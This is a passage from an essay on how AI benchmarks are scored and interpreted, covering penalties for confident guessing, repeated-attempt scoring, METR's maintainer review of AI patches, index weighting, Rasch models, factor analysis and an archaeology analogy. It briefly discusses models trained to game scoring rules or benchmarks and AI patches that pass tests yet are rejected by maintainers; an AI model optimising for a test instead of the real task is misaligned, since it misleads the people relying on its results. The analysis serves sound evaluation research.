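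Adding the penalty afterwards would also be unfair to X, which may have guessed because the original rules didn't penalize wrong answers. The new scores would measure how useful its answers were, but not how well it can judge which answers are likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state the penalty in the instructions for each question. At a confidence threshold of 50 percent, a wrong answer would lose one point, and at 90 percent it would lose nine. They note that some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have done much the same.

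A scoring rule can affect the answers themselves as well as their marks, especially if developers train their models to do well under it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports training models with different rewards for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced the number of wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Right once, or right every time

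A model can give different answers to the same question on different attempts, so evaluators also have to decide how many attempts count. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants with changes such as different names or layout. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had sometimes got wrong, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on everyday questions.

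Each model answered every question six times, and Kelly and colleagues calculated several scores from those answers. Suppose a model gets a question right five times out of six.

- Its chance of being right on one attempt, picked at random, is 83 percent.
- Its chance of being right at least once in four attempts is 100 percent, because only one of the six answers is wrong.
- Its chance of being right on all four is 33 percent. There are 15 ways to pick four answers from six, and only five of them leave out the wrong one.

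Under the strictest score, a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly on four attempts, 16 correct answers in all. The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on a single attempt but averaged 85.8 percent on the strictest score. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at the bottom of the list, scored 68.7 percent on a single attempt and 18.6 percent on the strictest score. When one correct answer anywhere in the family is enough, it scored 98.8 percent, and 14 of the 18 models tied at 100 percent under that rule.

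The models rank in almost the same order on the single-attempt score and the strict one, but the gaps between them change. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. The arithmetic is the same as in the booking code example, with attempts in place of characters.

The strict score would be hard on people too. The people who tried the original questions got 90.8 percent of them right. Someone with that chance of success on each of 16 independent attempts would get all 16 right only about 21 percent of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, since a person who understands one question in a family is likely to understand the rest. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on repeated attempts or on the variants, so nobody knows how a person would score.

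They conclude that lack of ability rarely explains the best models' failures, since these models succeed at least once in nearly every family. This assumes that the four questions in a family test the same ability. On average, about half of the models' losses on the strict measure came from questions they got wrong all six times. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. Reviewers had judged that all four had the same logic, but the results suggest that this variant may require something the others don't.

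Kelly and colleagues also had to decide how to score refusals. They counted them as failures because the questions are harmless, which seems reasonable. Counting refusals and other missing answers as correct would have raised Claude Opus 5.5's strict score from 63.0 to 67.4 percent.

A programmer who can test each attempt and discard the bad ones may accept a model that is right once in four tries. Someone who plans to let a model answer passengers unsupervised all day should use the strict measure, or something like it.

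### Who decides what is correct

A language model marked the answers in Humanity's First Exam. A model from another company reviewed the answers marked wrong and classified only about 3 percent of them as possibly defensible. That is reassuring, but people seldom disagree about questions such as how many mugs are steaming, and they disagree much more about whether a piece of code is good enough.

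Some of the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, and even a sound test can check only what the code does. A project's maintainers also have to read the code and may have to work with it for years, so METR (2026) asked some maintainers whether they would accept the patches that pass the tests.

METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, mixed with 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI.

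The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches. METR took this as a sign of how much such decisions vary and set 68 percent as the standard for the models, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24.2 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

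The adjustment assumes that the maintainers rejected good human patches more or less at random. If they did, it is fair to make the same allowance for the models. But if the projects have become stricter over the years, the old patches may fall short of today's standards, and the larger, unadjusted gap of 34.9 points would better reflect what a maintainer would accept now.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and those are failures by almost any standard. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The gap varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. METR had only one maintainer from pytest, so we can't tell whether the larger gap reflects the project's high standards or that maintainer's.

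METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. When it checked 27 issues, it found only one where they would have accepted a patch that failed. But it didn't choose those issues at random, and the overly narrow tests OpenAI found suggest the true share may be higher.

METR does not call the gap a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and the models are now more than a year old. But the choice of judge made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers.

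Passing tests and maintainers' approval measure different things, so neither is simply the right standard. Someone who needs a script to run once this afternoon can rely on good tests and ignore the style. A company that wants to add a model's code to a product it will maintain for ten years should care more about what the maintainers think. Once evaluators have stated the model's intended use, they can often give good reasons for preferring one scoring rule to another.

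The ferry team could settle its argument about "She takes the 9:10 boat" in the same way. If the model's answer will go straight to a countdown clock at the dock, that reply is useless, and the program correctly required "10". If a passenger will read it, the reply is fine. But the team set out to measure "practical reasoning", and nobody can tell from that name alone whether a model that finds the right boat but leaves out the minutes deserves the point.

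## Does reporting the raw score avoid these assumptions?

Once the ferry team has marked its 200 answers, it could count the correct ones, divide by 200 and publish 75 percent, without choosing weights or fitting a statistical model. Many people would trust that figure more than one from statistical software, for decent reasons.

Anyone who has the marks can repeat the count and get the same raw score. The score also doesn't depend on anyone else's results, so 150 out of 200 stays the same whatever a rival company releases. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, by contrast, uses a statistical model to combine many benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that an AI model's value can shift slightly as other results come in, even if nobody has tested that model again.

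A simple total can even be more accurate than an ability estimate from a more elaborate model. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, compared the two using simulated test results, so they knew each test taker's true ability. In many conditions, the total tracked true ability better in most samples, and where it did worse, the difference was never large. The elaborate method has to estimate every item's properties from a limited sample, and errors in those estimates can outweigh its advantages.

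### Every total has weights

Adding up answers without weights gives each answer the same weight. If a test covers more than one subject, each subject counts in proportion to its number of items.

Suppose a benchmark has 70 coding items and 30 law items, and two models take it.

| Model | Coding items solved | Law items solved | Raw total | Score if subjects count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 of 70 (80%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 68 | 60 |
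| B | 42 of 70 (60%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 66 | 70 |

A leads by two points on the raw total, and B leads by ten if the subjects count equally. If coding has a share *w* of the weight and law has the rest, the scores are:

$$A = 80w + 40(1-w) \qquad B = 60w + 80(1-w)$$

The two scores are equal when *w* is two thirds, so A is ahead only if coding has more than two thirds of the weight. The raw total gives coding 70 percent. With 66 coding items and 34 law items, and the same success rates, B would have won by 66.8 to 66.4. The team may have included so many coding items because it knew many programmers and only one lawyer, without anyone believing that coding matters more than twice as much as law.

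Some publishers set the weights deliberately. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 gives knowledge work, coding, science and a "general" category a quarter of the weight each. The 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which a model does by typing commands into a computer, count for 10 percent of the index. The 3,000 factual questions in AA-Omniscience count for 15 percent, so one terminal task counts about as much as 30 factual questions.

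Counting every item equally would be worse. Of the 5,156 items in the nine benchmarks, 4,000 are in the general category. An unweighted total would give that category 78 percent of the weight and coding less than 4 percent, presumably because factual questions are much easier to write than coding tasks.

The company's choice of scale can also act as a weight. One of the nine benchmarks, AA-Briefcase, produces ratings like chess ratings. To fit them into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's rating and divides by 2,000. Since the benchmark has 15 percent of the weight, a lead of 200 rating points adds 1.5 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same lead add three points.

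A weighted average of this kind only requires weights that suit whoever is using the number, so knowledge work and science don't need to share an underlying ability. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* reweights the company's tests for particular professions by how often each kind of task comes up in the work, which seems a sensible way to set the weights. But the company also calls its main index "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence". Intelligence is a construct, and a set of weights can't establish that the tests measure it.

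Readers who have the category scores can change the weights. Raschka's online gallery of language models lists Mistral Large 4 with 26.0 on the index, made up of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. A reader who gives half the weight to knowledge work and splits the rest evenly would get 30.9. One who cares mostly about science, and gives that half the weight instead, would get 21.7.

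### When a plain total is enough

People who design school and psychological tests have studied for decades how much a total leaves out. They use item response models, which are statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from the test taker's ability and the item's properties. The simplest is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and it is the one that Truong and colleagues used to find suspicious items:

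$$p = \sigma(\theta - z) = \frac{e^{\theta - z}}{1 + e^{\theta - z}}$$

As before, θ is ability and *z* is difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent when ability is one unit higher than difficulty and to 88 percent when it is two units higher.

Suppose a test has an easy item with a difficulty of 0 and a hard one with a difficulty of 2. A weak system with an ability of 0 has a 50 percent chance of getting the easy item right and a 12 percent chance of getting the hard one right. For a strong system with an ability of 2, the chances are 88 percent and 50 percent. Now suppose one of the two systems got the hard item right and the easy one wrong. If answers to the two items are independent, this result is no evidence that it was the strong system, because each system had about a 6 percent chance of producing it.

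But the report is no evidence either way, because both systems produce this result 6 percent of the time. The weak system has a 12 percent chance of passing the hard item and a 50 percent chance of failing the easy one, and for the strong system the two percentages are swapped. The strong system is more likely to pass the hard item but less likely to fail the easy one, and under the Rasch formula these effects cancel exactly.

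They always do, whatever the ability. The odds of passing an item (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are *e* to the power θ − *z*. So the relative chance of passing only the hard item or only the easy one is:

$$\frac{P(\text{hard only})}{P(\text{easy only})} = \frac{e^{\theta - z_{\text{hard}}}}{e^{\theta - z_{\text{easy}}}} = e^{\,z_{\text{easy}} - z_{\text{hard}}}$$

The result no longer depends on ability. The same reasoning applies to swapping any right answer for any wrong one on a longer test, so two sets of answers with the same total give the same evidence about ability, whichever items the system passed.

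The formula assumes that every item separates strong systems from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops that assumption by giving each item a slope, α:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha(\theta - z)\big)$$

Systems just below the difficulty of a high-slope item usually fail it, and systems just above usually pass it. Repeating the calculation for two items with slopes α₁ and α₂ leaves a factor of *e* to the power (α₁ − α₂)θ, so ability cancels only if the slopes are equal. Otherwise it matters which items the system passed, and all the evidence about ability is in a weighted total, where each correct answer counts for α points instead of one. A system that passes two items with a slope of 2 gets four points and ranks above a system that passes three items with a slope of 1.

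So the plain total is the best summary of ability only if three conditions hold. A single ability must underlie all the items. Among systems of equal ability, passing one item must not make a system more likely to pass another. The items must also all have the same slope.

Ranking test takers by raw score requires much weaker assumptions. Sijtsma and colleagues draw on a proof that Grayson published in 1988 for items marked right or wrong. The proof keeps the first two conditions and beyond them requires only that more ability never makes success less likely. Test takers with higher totals then have higher ability on average. The proof supports the order of the scores but not the size of the gaps between them, which fits what Jo and Wilson found when they compared average accuracy with a method that accounts for item difficulty.

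If coding and law are separate abilities, neither formula can determine whether A or B is better, because each represents ability with a single θ.

### When an item doesn't fit

Real results never follow the Rasch formula exactly, and test designers have argued since the 1960s about whether to change the formula or the test. In *Controversy and the Rasch model* (2004), the psychometrician David Andrich suggests that the two sides hold what Kuhn called legitimate but incompatible paradigms.

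One side thinks that a statistical model should describe the data, so if the items have different slopes, the model should allow for that. Andrich, who worked with Rasch, disagrees. In *Some Insights into Objective Measurement* (1998), he argues that the Rasch model sets the conditions that results must meet to count as measurements. When results don't meet them, he would examine the data to find out why rather than switch to a more flexible model.

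He argues that which of two items is harder should not depend on who takes the test, as it can when their slopes differ. Suppose the ferry question has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and a question about refunds has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5. A system with an ability of 0 has a 50 percent chance on the ferry question and a 27 percent chance on the refund question, so the refund question is harder for it. A system with an ability of 2 has an 88 percent chance on the ferry question and a 95 percent chance on the refund question, so the ferry question is harder for it.

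The drawback is that someone who insists on equal slopes may throw out good questions because they distinguish systems unusually well. That may be why most practitioners, according to *Issues in the Fit of Data to Psychometric Models*, work somewhere between the two extremes, though supporters of the Rasch model lean towards editing the data and users of models with more parameters lean towards changing the model.

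The ferry team would face this choice in the earlier example, where the systems best at the 180 sums were worst at the 20 questions about a friend at a party. A follower of Rasch would investigate the party questions and probably remove them or put them in a separate test. Someone who fitted the two-parameter model would probably find that the party questions had negative slopes, so each correct answer to one would lower a system's estimated practical reasoning. To avoid this, they could add a second ability to the model, but then they would have two scores and would have to decide how to combine them.

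A team that reports the plain total of all 200 answers has still kept the party questions and given them a tenth of the total weight, though it may feel that it has stayed out of the argument.

The choice may not matter much to someone who only wants a ranking. *IRT Modeling*, from LSAC, which runs the American law school admission test, reports simulations in which test takers usually ranked in a similar order with and without the misfitting items. An item that some systems pass because they are weak at everything else would presumably distort the ranking more than the average misfitting item.

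### A percentage with no ability behind it

A defender of raw scores can decline to make any of these assumptions. If the ferry team claims only that the system answered 150 of these 200 questions correctly, the claim is true whether the answers came from one ability, ten abilities or a memorised answer key.

Sijtsma and colleagues defend something similar in psychology. They show that classical test theory, an older theory of how random error affects scores, doesn't require the items to measure the same thing. Its results about error would still apply to the sum of a person's blood pressure, driving speed, arithmetic score and anxiety score. They also compare total scores to the AEX, an index of 25 large companies on the Amsterdam stock exchange. Investors find the index useful without believing that one hidden factor causes all 25 share prices.

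The team can make a limited inference beyond its 200 questions without assuming a hidden ability. If it had drawn them at random from a long list of timetable problems, as the ferry company could draw messages from its log, it could estimate that the system would answer about 75 percent of the list correctly, with a margin of error of about six points.

This reply seems obvious, but it removes most of the objections to the raw score. It doesn't support the claims people usually want to make next. The team can still compare systems without a theory of reasoning. If a rival system answered 140 of the 200 questions, the team can report that its own system answered ten more. If the questions were drawn at random, and there were enough of them to rule out luck, it can add that its system would probably do better on the full list.

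Then somebody writes in the press release that the system "is better at practical reasoning". The scores haven't changed, but this claim requires either a single ability behind the answers or an agreed way of weighting several abilities. On Borsboom's account of validity, the claim is true only if practical reasoning exists and differences in it produced the ten extra answers.

The same is true of A and B. Everyone can accept that A solved 68 items and B solved 66. But only people who give coding more than two thirds of the weight, or who think one capability underlies both subjects, can claim that A is the more capable model. The second group would have to explain why A was far better at coding and B far better at law.

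Psychologists make this leap often enough that colleagues have objected. *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* quotes McNeish's complaint that researchers often use sum scores without evidence that they capture the intended construct or predict anything relevant. Mislevy traces the appeal of sums to a feeling that more good things are better, which people share to some extent with "apes, frogs, and guppies".

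### One scale for dozens of benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes the assumption of a single ability openly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, which uses this formula:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

It is the two-parameter formula with whole benchmarks in place of items. *C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A computer finds the values that best match all the known scores.

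Ho and colleagues had good reason not to take a plain average, because they had only 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Developers tend to run new models on new, hard benchmarks, so an average of the available scores could make a strong model look worse than an old one tested only on easy benchmarks. The formula adjusts for difficulty, so people can compare models that have few or no benchmarks in common.

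In return, it describes each model with a single number. Ho and colleagues write that it is "of course not the case" that one number cleanly captures a model's capabilities, but they wanted to see how far the simplest version would go. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation. But Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very good in its own field.

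People still influence the weights that the computer sets. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit gives its questions roughly twice as much weight, though no question or answer has changed. A subject can therefore gain influence because researchers published several small benchmarks on it instead of one big one, just as coding gained influence relative to law by having 70 items.

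For some purposes, the choice of benchmarks makes little difference. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares Epoch's index with a measure built from a different set of benchmarks. Across 118 versions of AI models, the two had a correlation of 0.95. The paper also calculates a rate from demand for the models, and that rate changed by only about 3 percent when one measure was replaced with the other.

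### How many abilities?

If the models that were best at coding were always best at law too, any reasonable set of weights would give the same ranking. Rankings on different benchmarks do agree more than one might expect. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

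Part of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, height and vocabulary both increase with age, so an index combining them would rank children aged 5 to 15 very consistently. That wouldn't mean height and vocabulary are the same ability, and the index would be nearly useless for comparing two ten-year-olds.

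Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to separate the two effects. He used the scores of 96 configurations of recent AI models (each one model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. He applied factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that could account for the correlations between benchmarks. When he extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation that the benchmarks share, but release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor. When he adjusted every score for release date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6 percent, though with so few models he couldn't rule out that the true drop was zero.

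Zhu then tested whether the work benchmarks measure something of their own. By the rule he had chosen in advance, the data supported only one factor, so the work benchmarks didn't form a separate one. He also tried to predict each work benchmark from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation and three factors explained 81 percent, so the average misses a little. But when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well, the average did better than the three factors.

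Earlier studies found different numbers of factors. Zhu lists a study of 591 models that found one general factor, a study of 29 models that found three and a study of 60 models that found eight. He attributes the disagreement partly to the rules researchers use to decide when to stop counting. The *ADELE technical blog* adds that the number depends on how diverse the tests are, and that psychologists took decades to assemble a wide enough range for people. A researcher who gave models only maths tests would be unlikely to discover that they also have social skills.

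Even a clear finding of one factor wouldn't show that there is one ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work to improve each one.

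The article finds one large pattern in the scores, which accounts for about half of the variation, and a second that is barely distinguishable from chance. Models that rank high on the second are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. A colleague of the writer immediately recognised this as a description of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that hadn't made its models exceptional at maths, which the writer takes as weak evidence for the contingent world.

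The two worlds differ most for jobs that nobody has tested. In the deep world, the ferry company could expect a model with a high index value to be good with stranded passengers, even if no benchmark includes that task. In the contingent world, the model's performance would depend on whether its developer had worked on something similar.

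## If theory cannot be removed, are the results arbitrary?

The ferry team made assumptions when it chose its questions, dropped some of them, marked the answers and totalled the scores. A sceptic might conclude that the 75 percent result reflects the team more than the model. Archaeologists had a similar dispute over Hodder's article on excavation. Fekri Hassan criticised it in the same journal three months later (*Beyond the surface*, 1997), and Hodder defended himself the next year in *Whose rationality?* The title refers to the question of whose standards should decide between interpretations, which archaeologists still debate.

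In *Ian Hodder says archaeology is bullshit. My reply*, Smith (2018), a scientific archaeologist, objects to a later article by Hodder. He reads Hodder as accusing scientific archaeologists of projecting present concerns onto the past. He replies that nobody can accuse others of "post-truth" research without a workable idea of truth, and that Hodder is wrong to see science as a search for universal laws.

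A workable idea of truth doesn't require theory-free observations, so someone could make Smith's objection and still accept most of what Hodder says about pits and hearths. Hodder told the Goddess groups that some claims about Çatalhöyük had no evidence behind them, which he could hardly say if he thought all interpretations were equally good. In his chapter on reflexive method, he says that archaeologists can't impose their authority in the name of objective science, and must argue for it from a well-informed understanding of the data. He thinks that understanding is better informed when other people can challenge it. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what would make a challenge succeed.

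### Evidence that could have gone the other way

The philosophers Peter Kosso and Alison Wylie accept that archaeologists need theory to interpret their evidence, but argue that the evidence can still count against a claim if the theory used to interpret it is independent of that claim.

Suppose an archaeologist believes that wall paintings at a site became more elaborate over time, and dates each room by how elaborate its paintings are. She can't then use those dates as evidence for her belief, because she assumed it in order to get them. Radiocarbon dates rest on theory too, about how fast carbon-14 decays and how much of it living things take in. But that theory implies nothing about paintings. If the most elaborate room turns out to be among the oldest, she has a problem. (She might blame the sample, since a roof beam can be much older than the room below it. She could then date some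 seeds from the floor.)

Independence is always relative to a claim. The same dates would be useless to someone who wanted to test the theory of radioactive decay.

Lucas, in *Understanding the Archaeological Record*, describes a dilemma that troubled archaeologists in the 1970s and 1980s, who seemed to have to choose between safe, dull description and exciting speculation. He says the dilemma depended on a naive view of theory and data, and cites Wylie among those who have moved past it. If independent evidence can test an interpretation, archaeologists can say interesting things about the past without merely speculating. But the interpretation has to be definite enough to fail the test. Lucas also reports Matthew Johnson's complaint that some theories are so vague that they fit any data. "Practical reasoning" risks being this vague.

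Hodder's chapter contains a good test case. Hodder notes in *Ethics and Archaeology* that archaeologists normally ask questions that other academics consider topical or that interest their donors. At Çatalhöyük, the Goddess groups' interest in an ancient matriarchy gave the project a reason to investigate the role of women, and Hodder proposed using ancient DNA. People there built one house on top of another and buried their dead beneath the floors. Hodder reasoned that in a female-centred society, the people in successive houses should be related through the female line.

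DNA can distinguish this from a male line because children inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers. If daughters stayed in the house and their husbands moved in, the women buried beneath successive floors should share a mitochondrial type. If sons stayed and their wives moved in, the women's types should vary, and the men should share a type of Y chromosome, which passes from father to son. If the town had ten equally common mitochondrial types, three unrelated women from successive houses would all share a type in only one case in a hundred, so a long run of matches would be hard to dismiss as chance.

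The theory behind this test comes from genetics and doesn't depend on anyone's view of the Goddess. Hodder admits that the test also needs some difficult archaeological assumptions, such as that the people buried beneath a house had lived in it. This assumption is less independent, because it is part of the same idea of family homes that the test is supposed to examine. But the DNA could also count against the assumption, since the bodies beneath a house might show neither pattern if people brought their dead from all over town.

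When Hodder wrote, the DNA could have favoured a female line, a male line or neither. The visitors' interests determined the question but not the answer. A female line wouldn't have proved the visitors right, because families can pass houses down through women while men hold most of the power. A male line would have been stronger evidence against a matriarchy than a female line would have been for it.

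Another of the project's sponsors, a credit card company, wanted to present the obsidian exchanged at Çatalhöyük as the origin of the credit card. Hodder writes that many sponsors and politicians wanted the site to be the biggest, earliest or most original of its kind. Much of the new work instead made it look more ordinary, which disappointed them and put the project's income at risk. Hodder isn't neutral about his own project, but the findings he reports went against his financial interest.

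Interests can still distort the overall picture without changing any single answer. A team that asks only about descent will learn a lot about descent and little about farming. That is a fair criticism of a research programme, but it does not show that the programme's results are arbitrary.

### When agreement is cheap

Suppose another team writes 200 questions about bus timetables, and the models rank in the same order as on the ferry questions. This makes it less likely that something odd about ferries favoured one model. But it doesn't show whether timetable sums are a good test of practical reasoning, because both teams assumed they are.

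Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose each of two benchmarks has a 20 percent chance of putting the worse of two models first. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. But suppose that 15 of those 20 percentage points come from an assumption that both teams share, which misleads both benchmarks whenever it is false. Each benchmark then needs only about a 6 percent chance of going wrong for its own reasons to make up the 20 percent. The chance that both put the worse model first is:

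$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.059^2 \approx 0.153$$

The second benchmark has reduced the risk from 20 percent to about 15 percent, instead of to 4 percent. A hundred more benchmarks with the same assumption would not reduce it below 15 percent.

Freiesleben and Zezulka, in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give evaluators a way to find shared assumptions. They write every argument from a benchmark score in the same form:

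$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

The measured performance of a set of models, *M(F)*, and a set of further assumptions, *A*, must together imply the conclusion, *I*. Evaluators should state the conclusion they want, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. These are four of the steps the ferry team might want to take, with the conditions Freiesleben and Zezulka attach to them.

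| Step | The team's claim | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would get about 75 percent on new questions of the same sort | The test questions are independent of the model, come from random sampling and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other reasoning benchmarks | Its performance holds up on related tasks and data, and its score is informative about other scoring rules |
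| Conceptualization | It is this good at practical reasoning | The tasks capture what matters in practical reasoning, the questions cover its range and the scoring rule reflects success |
| Decision | The company should put it on the help desk | The rule for choosing a model reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

Each row needs new assumptions, and evidence that supports one row may not support the next. The bus benchmark helps with extrapolation, though only to a closely related case, and does not help with conceptualization.

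For a hidden capability, Freiesleben and Zezulka add two more conditions. Somebody must supply a plausible theory of what the capability is and how it relates to others, and the test must sample the behaviour that the theory connects with it. They explicitly reject the idea that benchmarks could give us a science without theory. Their framework is demanding, and they admit that psychologists have struggled for decades to meet such conditions for people. (The conditions are also sufficient rather than necessary, so a team that fails one may still have a decent argument.)

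### Two attempts to check a conclusion

One of their examples is ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress in image classification generally. But they had been using the same test images for years, and might have been adopting whatever methods happened to suit those images.

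In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to collect a new set of images, which the existing models couldn't have been tuned to. The models did 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images but ranked in the same order. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models. If years of tuning had caused the drop, one would expect it to be at least as large for newer models, so Recht's team attributed it to small differences in how they had collected the images.

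Other researchers have since built datasets that differ from ImageNet more deliberately. When they trained six well-known learning algorithms from scratch on one of these, ImageNot, they found gains similar to those on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a good guide to which model is better, but not to how often a model will be right elsewhere. So researchers could still use the scores to compare models, because those comparisons held up when the images changed.

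These checks don't test another assumption, that one label is enough for each ImageNet photograph. About a fifth of the photographs could reasonably have several. To allow for this, ImageNet counts a model as correct if the official label is among its five guesses. A model that guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer therefore gets full marks. One that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign fails, even if the dog is sitting in a street. A new set of photographs with one label each can't show whether one label is enough. When experts allowed several labels per image, the gains from one model to the next shrank.

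The other example is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Researchers used surveys of more than 4,200 American families to predict how their children would be doing at 15, including their school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. They submitted 160 models, and all of them predicted poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for losing a job.

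The 160 teams used many different methods, so it is unlikely that they all failed because they chose the wrong kind of model. But they all worked from the same surveys, so their failures are not independent evidence that lives are unpredictable. If the interviewers never asked about something important, no team could use it, however clever its method. Similarly, 160 archaeologists could independently study the same context sheets and agree that a site had no small beads, even though the excavators didn't use a sieve and could have missed them.

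Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had got wrong. One girl had done better than predicted, apparently because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't recorded. The interviews also revealed coarse measurements, mistakes in the records and events that happened after the last survey used for prediction. Another study, of people in their forties, reached 0.53 on the same scale when it predicted hourly wages. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the conclusion that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. They conclude only that predictions from the data people usually have are likely to be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups.

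Forty interviews did more to test that conclusion than another forty models would have, because the interviewers weren't limited to the answers in the survey. Much the same is true of benchmarks. Rankings on different benchmarks often agree, but part of that agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, and adding more similar tests won't remove it. Using a model on the help desk would test the ferry team's claim more independently, because passengers wouldn't write their questions to fit the team's definition of practical reasoning.

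Even a measure of success at work can share an assumption with the benchmark. Suppose the ferry company counts a conversation as a success if the passenger doesn't write back. If a model confidently gives the wrong departure time, the conversation will count as a success until the passenger misses the boat. If the benchmark also rewards confident guesses, the two measures will agree because they share the same flaw. The company would do better to check the model's answers against the timetable.

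### When developers train for the test

The comparison with archaeology has held up fairly well so far, but a benchmark can change the next model, while recording a burial differently can't change what people buried 9,000 years ago. Developers see which systems score well, copy their methods and train new systems to do better. This threatens the first condition in the table, that the test questions are independent of the model.

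Kalaitzidis thinks that the damage goes further. He separates three things that can go wrong, and the ferry benchmark can illustrate all of them.

- Contamination is the simplest. The model has seen Mira's question in training and remembers that the answer is ten.
- Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, concerns measures that people use as targets. Developers train on thousands of timetable problems, and scores rise without much improvement in practical reasoning. But everyone still has the same idea of practical reasoning and could notice the difference.
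- Circularity means that the idea itself changes. After some years of this, people in the field use "practical reasoning" to mean the sort of thing that the ferry benchmark tests. Nobody notices that models can't tell when a friend wants to leave a party, because nobody thinks of that as practical reasoning any more.

In the third case, a better score does show more of what people now call practical reasoning, so circularity is harder to detect than the other two. Kalaitzidis argues that the field then mistakes the limits it runs into for ordinary engineering problems and tries to overcome them with more data and longer training.

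Some history fits this account. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that DARPA, the American military research agency, grew tired of researchers who promised machines that could see or translate and then failed to deliver them. In the late 1980s it began to judge them on narrow problems with shared data and hidden test examples. Benchmarks were a way to avoid arguing about general intelligence, but people now use the scores as evidence of general capabilities. Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite work showing that research has concentrated on a few datasets, and an argument that a dominant benchmark favours methods that suit its quirks.

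This is decent evidence that benchmarks influence which systems people build, but weaker evidence that they change what people mean by a capability. Language models can do far more than the systems DARPA funded, and that alone might explain why people talk about general capabilities again.

Kalaitzidis also says that the limits are invisible from inside the field, which is too strong. METR is firmly inside the field, and it asked maintainers to review patches that had passed the tests. The maintainers rejected about half of them, so the benchmark evidently hadn't replaced their own idea of good code. The danger seems greatest for capabilities with no equivalent of maintainers, where few people outside the field have any reason to care what the capability's name means.

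### Must a benchmark identify the mechanism?

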